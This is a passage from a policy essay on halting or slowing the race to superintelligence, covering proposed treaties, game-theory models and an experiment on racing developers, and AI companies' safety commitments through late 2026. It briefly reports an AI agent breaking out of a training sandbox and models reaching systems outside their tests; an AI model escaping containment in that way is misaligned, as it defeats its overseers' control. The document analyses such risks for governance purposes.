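Governments could abuse the powers such an agreement would give them. They would monitor data centres and track researchers, and two of them could veto everybody else's plans. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the present course is worse, because whoever built an aligned superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and one to ten people might control it. They suggest limiting the new powers by law and making them as transparent as possible. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the world would give up some freedom now to prevent a concentration of power that might never have happened.

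The risk of war is a harder objection to answer. Under the draft, members agree not to treat a justified attack on a data centre as an act of aggression, but a country that never signed has made no such promise. Scher and colleagues would allow military strikes only after other measures had failed, except in an emergency. But emergencies are likely, because a state that saw a rival making rapid progress might have only weeks to act. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a war would be justified to save humanity, though someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could reasonably disagree.

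A halt would also protect the companies already ahead, because they could keep selling their existing models while newcomers could not legally train competitors. But these companies could not build the better models their share prices depend on, and Scher and colleagues expect a halt to be costly for the industry and financial markets. Plan A would leave training to existing companies but make them publish their research, which would remove part of their advantage.

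Finally, delay would postpone cures and other benefits. Scher and colleagues reply that existing models would remain available and research on particular applications could continue, but they accept that the world would forgo some benefits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers" and that people could enjoy the benefits only if they avoided the risks. Plan A predicts spectacular growth during the slowdown, with the economy more than doubling in some years, but this assumes millions of human-level AIs can work safely under guard. Alexander points out that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen during a long delay, and thinks this favours waiting decades at most.

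### What remains for voluntary restraint

None of these schemes relies on voluntary restraint by companies, but such restraint may still be useful until an agreement is in place. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring becomes harder as chips spread, methods improve and governments start to build secret facilities. If the leading developers slow down, there will be fewer dangerous models to control when inspections begin. Some of the equipment for monitoring chips is also not ready, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to develop.

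Voluntary restraint may also serve as practice for enforced limits. Lifland welcomes Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, partly because companies would learn how to operate a waiting period before governments required a longer one. Placing outside evaluators inside companies could similarly give future inspectors some experience. Scher and colleagues include voluntary commitments and disclosures as early steps on a possible path to the agreement they propose, though they mean commitments by governments.

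A company's restraint is a less useful signal to China, because a company cannot promise that its competitors or its government will stop. Lifland's opening pause is meant to show that the whole country is serious, so the American government would almost certainly have to impose it.

Deterrence by sabotage depends least on voluntary restraint, because it relies on each government's fear of what its rivals would do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one company would achieve little directly by declining to build superintelligence, since a superintelligence built by anyone else would kill that company's employees too.

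## When self-interested rivals slow down: models and experiments

The payoff tables used earlier were based on assumptions about what each outcome was worth to each developer. In formal models, those values depend on how dangerous the technology is, how much profit it brings and how quickly developers learn what their rivals are doing. These models can show when purely self-interested developers would slow down without a treaty.

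### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and precautions slow a team down. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If that level is 0.7, the AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

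A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally safe rival, so it gains *se*ε/μ. But its AI is also more dangerous in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that value is 1 or more, they take every precaution.

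If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its precautions just enough to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2, so the largest possible gap in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

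| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams, more enmity and more information all raise the risk, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough, adding teams lowers the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took a gamble. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

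A team with a known lead of at least *e* takes every precaution out of self-interest alone, much as a clear leader pauses in the 2026 moratorium model. But no team in the model can decline to build the AI, and each chooses its precautions only once, so the model cannot show whether one developer's restraint would lead others to hold back, as supporters of coordinated restraint hope.

### When rivals can respond

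*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models developers that can observe and respond to each other. At every moment, each of two firms chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1, as alignment research and institutions improve. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, or rate of disaster per unit of time, that may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm can avoid all risk by pacing along the threshold at speed *g*.

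Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate *e*^(α*A* − β*B*), where *e* is now Euler's number. The firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as under the actual risk curve. Two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regimes.

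| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing |

Each cutoff is the amount that racing adds to a firm's profit growth. A firm that races instead of pacing develops faster by 1 − *g*. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by only (1 − *g*)(α − β), because each firm's progress reduces the other's profits. If the hazard is smaller than that, the firms prefer a race over mutual restraint, as in Deadlock. If only one firm races, its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)α. A hazard larger than that outweighs even the gain from racing alone.

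The paper works through an example with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so the example falls in the middle regime. For two firms that start level on the threshold, the value of each course, per unit of initial profit, is:

- Both pace: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400
- Both race: 1 / (*r* − α + β + 0.9) = 1/2.9 = 0.345

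Both firms would be 16% better off if they both paced than if they both raced, but either outcome can last. Suppose one firm is on the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind and will race whatever happens. The leader gets 0.340 if it paces until the other catches up and then races, but 0.345 if it races from the start, so it doesn't slow down.

The loss from trying is small, however. If the follower is willing to pace once it has caught up, the leader's payoff from slowing down rises to 0.370. By a simple calculation that is not in the paper, slowing down is the better choice if the leader sees more than about a 17% chance that the follower will pace. That is much lower than the 50% in the stag hunt table because here the leader can resume racing as soon as it sees that the follower won't stop.

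Each firm's readiness to resume racing also helps keep pacing stable. In the paper's simplest arrangement, both firms pace until either one races, and then both race forever. This arrangement is fragile because the punishment for breaking it is the disaster-prone race that both firms wanted to avoid. The threat is still credible in the middle regime, because a firm facing a rival that will race regardless does best to race too.

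Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff from 1.0 to 0.8, and perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. A higher hazard and more patient firms also favour pacing. Safety research makes use of the time that restraint provides, and it also makes restraint more attractive by reducing what a firm gives up when it stays within safe limits.

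Restraint also has to begin early enough. Two firms already above the threshold must pause until safety catches up, and while they wait they bear the risk without growing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formulas imply that they will wait only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Otherwise they race, even though the same two firms could have settled on pacing if they had started at the threshold. This is a reason to doubt that developers can safely delay restraint until the danger is obvious.

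### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, but AI companies have internal models that outsiders know little about. The paper therefore adds a lag, *L*, between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to produce profits and risk. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival reacts.

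The paper proves that in the middle regime pacing can last only up to a maximum lag, but it doesn't calculate that lag for its example. The proof also requires the hazard to have an upper limit, whereas the hazard in the example keeps growing. The calculation below, which is not from the paper, uses the same numbers as the example but fixes the hazard at 0.9 everywhere above the threshold.

While the cheat races and its rival is still pacing, the cheat's profits shrink in present value at a net rate of *r* − α + β*g* + 0.9 = 2.4. Once both race, the rate is 2.9. The value of cheating works out at:

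*B*(*L*) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) × *e*^(−2.4*L*)

Cheating is worth 0.345 if it is discovered immediately, the same as a race from the start, and 0.417 if it is never discovered, more than the 0.400 from pacing. Cheating and pacing are worth the same when *e*^(−2.4*L*) = 0.232, which gives a lag of *L* ≈ 0.61. Pacing can last if firms discover cheating sooner than that, and otherwise it collapses.

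These units of time have no fixed length in months, but in 0.61 units a developer that cheats gains enough capability to raise its profits about 84% above what they would have been under pacing. Pacing can therefore last despite a fair amount of secrecy in this example, though the limit depends heavily on the hazard. The longest lag pacing can withstand is only 0.20 units at a hazard of 0.7, and 0.87 units at a hazard of 0.95. Above a hazard of 1.0, pacing can last whatever the lag, because breaking away is no longer worth the risk.

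*Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through evaluators placed inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found teams safest when they knew least. The results differ because they concern different kinds of information. In the older model, teams learn how capable everyone is and then choose their precautions once. Knowing that a race is close tempts a team to cut corners, and no team can respond to what another does. In the newer model, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can react, so a firm that cheats loses much of what it hoped to gain.

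In practice, an evaluator who confirms that a company has slowed down may also reveal how narrow its lead is. Evaluators could probably avoid part of this problem by reporting whether a company has kept to an agreed pace without publishing details of what its models can do.

### A player that does not mind disaster

Both firms in this model want to stay in business, so the shared danger restrains them. It would not restrain a malicious actor. The extension below, also not in the paper, replaces one firm with a player that races regardless of the risk. It keeps the numbers of the original example, including a hazard that starts at zero and grows steadily above the threshold. The other firm still cares only about its profits.

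| The indifferent player | Careful firm's payoff if it paces | If it races |
|---|---|---|
| Starts level and races at full speed | 0.267 | 0.345 |
| Starts 0.1 behind and races at full speed | 0.340 (racing once caught) | 0.345 |
| Makes no progress | 0.500 | 0.472 |

The careful firm's best response to an equally capable player that never slows down is to race. The most advanced model gets more dangerous at the same speed whatever the firm does, so slowing down reduces its profits without improving safety. This would still be true if the technology were more dangerous.

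A lead helps only if the danger is great enough. At an effective hazard of 0.9, the careful firm does better to race however large its initial lead, because a pursuer at full speed keeps reducing its profits while it waits. Above 1.0, the careful firm would slow down and have some safe time until the pursuer arrived.

If the indifferent player cannot keep up, the careful firm does better to pace, because it alone determines how dangerous the most advanced model is. Repeating the calculation for players of intermediate speed shows that pacing stops being the better choice when the indifferent player moves at roughly half of full speed, which in this example is also the speed at which safety advances. A player slower than that never crosses the safety threshold.

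This result depends on how the risk changes as firms advance. If the hazard jumps to a constant 0.9 as soon as anyone crosses the threshold, a firm with a stationary rival gets a payoff of 0.526 from racing and 0.500 from pacing. It would race even with nobody catching up, because going further past the threshold doesn't raise the hazard. A profit-seeking firm may therefore be reckless even without a malicious actor.

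Where the risk does grow, a terrorist group with a thousandth of the leader's budget resembles the player that cannot keep up, so it gives a careful developer little reason to race. A well-funded state whose ruler would accept any risk to avoid defeat is a much more serious obstacle to restraint, even if that ruler doesn't want to harm anyone.

### Not knowing which kind of rival one faces

A developer usually can't tell whether its rival would stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor joined, but Amodei thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask how much rivals must trust each other in order to stop.

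In one model, two firms race until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger lasts only while at least one firm is still advancing. If both firms are known to be rational and can see each other stop, neither goes beyond a certain point, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops, and that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. With their illustrative numbers and an average delay of two units of time, their formulas give these results:

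- **Less than about a 9% chance that the rival is rational:** both firms always race until disaster strikes.
- **Between 9% and 17%:** rational firms may stop together at once or race forever, and neither is willing to stop first.
- **More than 17%:** stopping first can pay, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. If each thinks the other 50% likely to be rational, the chance is at most about 4%.

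These thresholds are low because racing in the example is so dangerous that even a slim chance of mutual restraint is worth more than a profitable race that will soon end in disaster.

When trust is very low, however, moderately good monitoring may be worse than poor monitoring. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 units of time on average, rational firms can stop together, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be too dangerous. If the delay is shorter, each prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. Stopping becomes possible again only when the average delay falls below about 0.56, because a firm that stops first can then count on a quick response. This problem disappears when trust is higher, and Fudenberg and Koh find that faster news then makes stopping first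 more attractive.

Stopping can be rational without preventing a disaster. If each firm is 90% likely to be rational, there is still a 19% chance that at least one never stops, and in this model disaster then follows with certainty. The low thresholds are evidence against the claim that no sensible firm would hold back while a reckless rival might exist, but not against the claim that a single reckless rival is enough to cause a catastrophe.

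### An experiment on falling behind

People may not behave like the calculating firms in these models. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this online in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, who had played in 172 pairs. Each participant ran an imaginary company racing against their partner's. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

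The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Players also earned points in each round: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the Unsafe player and 0.6 for the Safe one. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of this rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

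Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. Yet the temptation to cheat was strong in every group. A player who chose Unsafe just once against a partner who always chose Safe would win the whole prize. Even in the highest-risk group, that player would have only a 10% chance of losing it.

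From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted more Safe choices at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible (0.03 standard deviations). They had also expected willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't. The 10% group, which they added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect that was only just statistically significant.

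The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. The strongest pattern was that players copied each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the partner had just chosen it. In the most detailed analysis, the ratio was 1.8 for players who had just chosen Safe. Some of this pattern may reflect pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. In an analysis that allows for such differences between pairs, the ratio is only 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

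The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that players become reckless in response to a rival's recklessness than that they do so from fear of losing.

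The participants were also playing for a few pounds, could not talk or make promises, and risked only their own winnings. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is possible because a disaster hurts both firms, and the experiment cannot show how people would act under that kind of threat. But a maximum risk of 90% deterred participants no better than one of 60%, which gives some reason to doubt that telling developers about a greater danger will be enough to change their behaviour.

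### Promises backed by penalties

The experiment is based on a model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*. They simulate a population of developers who meet in races and tend to copy whoever does best. Unsafe developers move faster by a factor *s* but have a probability *p* of losing everything. When the final prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, the simulation produces three zones:

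- **If *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*:** developers act unsafely, and on average they are better off for it.
- **If *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*):** they would all be better off acting safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads.
- **If *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*):** safe behaviour spreads without outside help.

With a speed advantage of 1.5, the dilemma zone runs from a 33% risk to a 78% risk. Applying the same comparisons to the experiment's payoffs gives boundaries of about 13% and 66%, which puts one group of participants in each zone. Safe play should have prevailed in the group facing a 90% risk, but participants there chose Unsafe more than half the time. The participants were more reckless than the simulated developers, at least over a short game.

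Which strategy does best also depends on the length of the race. If developers expect to reach the prize soon, those who ignore safety tend to win. If the prize is very far off, the earnings in each round matter more, and developers who start safely and then copy their opponent's last move can do well. The belief that superintelligence is near may therefore undermine restraint, even though it is also the main reason for wanting it.

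*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to this model. Before a race, two developers can agree to act safely. The agreement binds them only if both accept it, and a developer who breaks it suffers a penalty that slows them down. Either the other developer or an outside institution can impose the penalty, but not on developers who never promised anything.

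Refusing to promise protects a developer from punishment but brings no net advantage in the simulation, because the most successful cooperators act safely only towards others who have promised. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers who keep their promises and punish those who don't become the most common type. Where the risk is low, unsafe developers still dominate. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage because, in this model, faster progress is worth the risk there.

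The result depends on effective penalties. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers make promises and break them. With an outside institution, weaker penalties also reduce safety in the dilemma zone. AI companies have no obvious way to slow a rival that breaks a promise, though a government could cut off the rival's chip supply. The model therefore supports voluntary agreements with compulsory enforcement, which lie between purely voluntary restraint and a treaty.

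A malicious actor could refuse to promise without penalty, and if others threaten to stop being careful, that may be what it wants.

### What the models leave out

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a race with no finish line. Capabilities and profits rise smoothly, and a firm that falls behind can catch up. If the first developer to reach superintelligence instead gained lasting control over the others, the threat to race in response to cheating would no longer deter cheating near the end of the race, because the cheater might win before anyone could react.

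Automated AI research would make this worse. Firms in the model have a fixed top speed, but a real developer could use its hidden AI systems to build better ones. If that doubled a cheat's speed in the example, the same lag would hide a lead three times as large.

Most of the newer results also concern only two players. Fudenberg and Koh extend their main argument for stopping to any number of firms, but only if each firm immediately sees the others' decisions and knows the others are rational.

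Some omissions make the models too pessimistic about restraint. In the models, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, but a real company that paused could move researchers from capabilities to safety. The modeled firms also lose only their profits in a disaster, while real executives who want to stay alive would presumably accept less risk.

The models also differ in how they treat existing AI systems. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends as soon as development stops. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a high but steady level of risk would prolong the race if existing systems remained dangerous forever, because firms that expect a disaster anyway have less to protect by stopping.

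Perhaps the most important assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is that the firms agree about the danger. Suppose instead that one firm correctly puts the constant hazard at 0.9 but the other believes it is 0.4. Below the lower cutoff of 0.5, racing is better than even perfect cooperation, so the second firm will race whatever the first offers. In practice it is as hard to restrain as a player that doesn't mind disaster, except that good evidence of the danger might change its mind.

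## Whether developers keep their promises and can prove it

In the models, rivals can hold each other to a slower pace only if each finds out soon enough when another breaks a promise. AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, so there is now some record of what happens to such promises when they become hard to keep.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Nine more had joined by the following summer. The companies promised, among other things, to search their models for dangerous flaws before release, to protect the models' weights (the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model), and to publish what the models could and could not do. None of the commitments required a company to slow down. They applied regardless of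 what rivals did, but specified no penalty for a company that ignored them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the low scores are better evidence that outsiders could not check the promise than that companies broke it. The difference hardly matters to a rival deciding whether to hold back, because it can act only on what it can see.

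The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closer to a promise to stop. Sixteen companies signed at first, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework by February 2025 that defined when a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. The text made no exception for competition. However, each company set its own thresholds, and nobody else had the authority to decide whether it had crossed one.

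METR found that 12 of the 20 signatories had such frameworks in 2025. xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It gave itself three more months, missed that date too, and released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 before finishing the framework in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety documentation only weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. These are fairly small failures, but publishing a document on time is much easier than giving up a model, so they give little reason for confidence that companies would hold back a major release if it crossed a threshold.

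In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

### How company policies came to depend on rivals

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever it could not meet the safety requirements it had set for them, even if its rivals did not stop. The policy made an exception for rivals only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would consult governments before using that exception.

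The October 2024 version had a wider exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, on the grounds that its models would then add little to the overall risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. So more than a year before Anthropic dropped the promise, it already depended partly on what rivals did.

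In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed a security standard about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that stricter standard. The standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the change, but rivals cannot put much trust in a requirement that a company can rewrite shortly before having to meet it.

The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the general promise to pause alone. A narrower commitment remains, to delay development if Anthropic has a significant lead, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has one. In November Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which suggests that this condition will seldom be met.

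Anthropic had always said that it might revise the policy, and it announced and explained the change, so calling this a broken promise goes a little too far. But the promise was supposed to hold the company back when restraint put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it lasted less than two and a half years.

OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

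Conditional promises like these can be reasonable. In a stag hunt, it makes sense to offer to cooperate if others do, and the threat to stop cooperating can keep them honest. But any frontier developer can trigger OpenAI's exception, including one that never promised anything. A single careless company could therefore give careful ones permission to lower their safeguards, which would do nothing to punish the careless company and would presumably be welcome to a malicious actor with a frontier model.

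California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though they can change it if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. Whether a developer has complied can depend on how its framework is worded. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards its framework required for systems with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI answered that the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

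### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs AI chips. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish for frontier models:

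1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

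The accord has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

All four layers concern how carefully a company builds its models but not how fast, so a signatory could comply fully and still race. No Chinese developer signed. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they accepted the measures whether or not they became law. They already had their own reasons to adopt them, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests.

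The accord may still help with restraint, because an outside auditor already examining a company's controls could later check whether the company had slowed down. After two months, it is too early to say how well the signatories are complying. Anthropic cited the accord in October when it announced that METR's staff had started work inside the company.

### The delays of autumn 2026

Two of the leading developers each slowed down alone that autumn, despite the argument that doing so gains a developer little because rivals will carry on. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a sandbox, an isolated environment the company was using for training. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the company later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

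Anthropic announced four steps on 30 November:

- It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.
- It moved more than 100 staff to safety work.
- It began an experimental waiting period of 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier". During that time it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

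Neither company made its pause conditional on its rivals' actions. OpenAI was responding to an incident, which any company might do to protect itself. Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted Anthropic's pretraining delay, and that the company wanted better weight security and alignment before it trained its next model. This makes Anthropic's delay the better evidence of voluntary restraint. The delay also went further than Anthropic's own policy appears to require, at least if the company does not consider its lead significant.

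These steps show that a company can slow down at least a little despite competition, but not that it could stop for a year or would keep waiting if a rival were about to overtake it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not.

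Outsiders can check some of the four steps much more easily than others. Anyone would notice if Anthropic released a new frontier model, but only people inside the company can tell whether pretraining has stopped, what the transferred staff now work on, or whether a model has sat unused for two weeks. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and so which have to wait.

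When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing". Anthropic could have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of their training. Another commenter replied that Amodei had been so public about the delay that an employee would probably expose it if it were fake.

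A third commenter thought Anthropic would not throw away its reputation for such a small gain unless superintelligence was only a few months off. That is plausible but not very reassuring, because a good reputation is valuable for what it brings later, so it restrains a company least when the company expects to win soon. The same problem arises in the game-theory models if the race has a finish line.

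A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman propose that the frontier labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

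In that last sentence, OpenAI promises to abstain, at least under some conditions, and it thinks every frontier lab should make the same promise. But the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Until somebody settles these questions, OpenAI has committed to very little that anyone could accuse it of breaking.

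### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator with an employee's access could answer most of the questions the LessWrong commenters raised. An evaluator who can read the records of what a company's chips are doing and talk to its engineers should be able to tell whether a large pretraining run is under way.

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees now have equipment from Anthropic and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and should not hold equity in the company they assess.

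METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information. In the November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, for example, METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended heavily on the missing evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

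This is a reasonable compromise for checking a promise to slow down, since METR could report, without revealing any methods, whether Anthropic had started its next training run. It works less well if rivals don't trust METR's judgement, because they cannot examine the evidence themselves. Staff at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had compared the full and public versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6,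 and found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly.

Reviewers can catch a weak argument more easily than a deliberate lie. After a pilot review in 2025, METR's reviewers warned that their methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the process. Employee-like access should help, but six people still have to monitor a very large company.

Karpf doubts that evaluators in this position can remain independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If they earn the same, he says, the money will come from funders who are deeply invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron, which failed to expose Enron's fraud. He also quotes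 the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Gyges is probably right about authority, but evaluators who can only publish their findings can still reassure rivals. If Anthropic threw METR out, rivals would notice and could draw their own conclusions. Karpf's point about pay is harder to answer while companies choose their own evaluators. The problem would be smaller if every developer had to pay into a fund and someone else assigned the evaluators, but this would need an organisation that no single company controlled.

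The same difficulties affect the disclosure of internal models. Such disclosure matters because a developer could keep its public releases on schedule while racing ahead in private. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries give California some warning but do not reassure competitors, who never see them.

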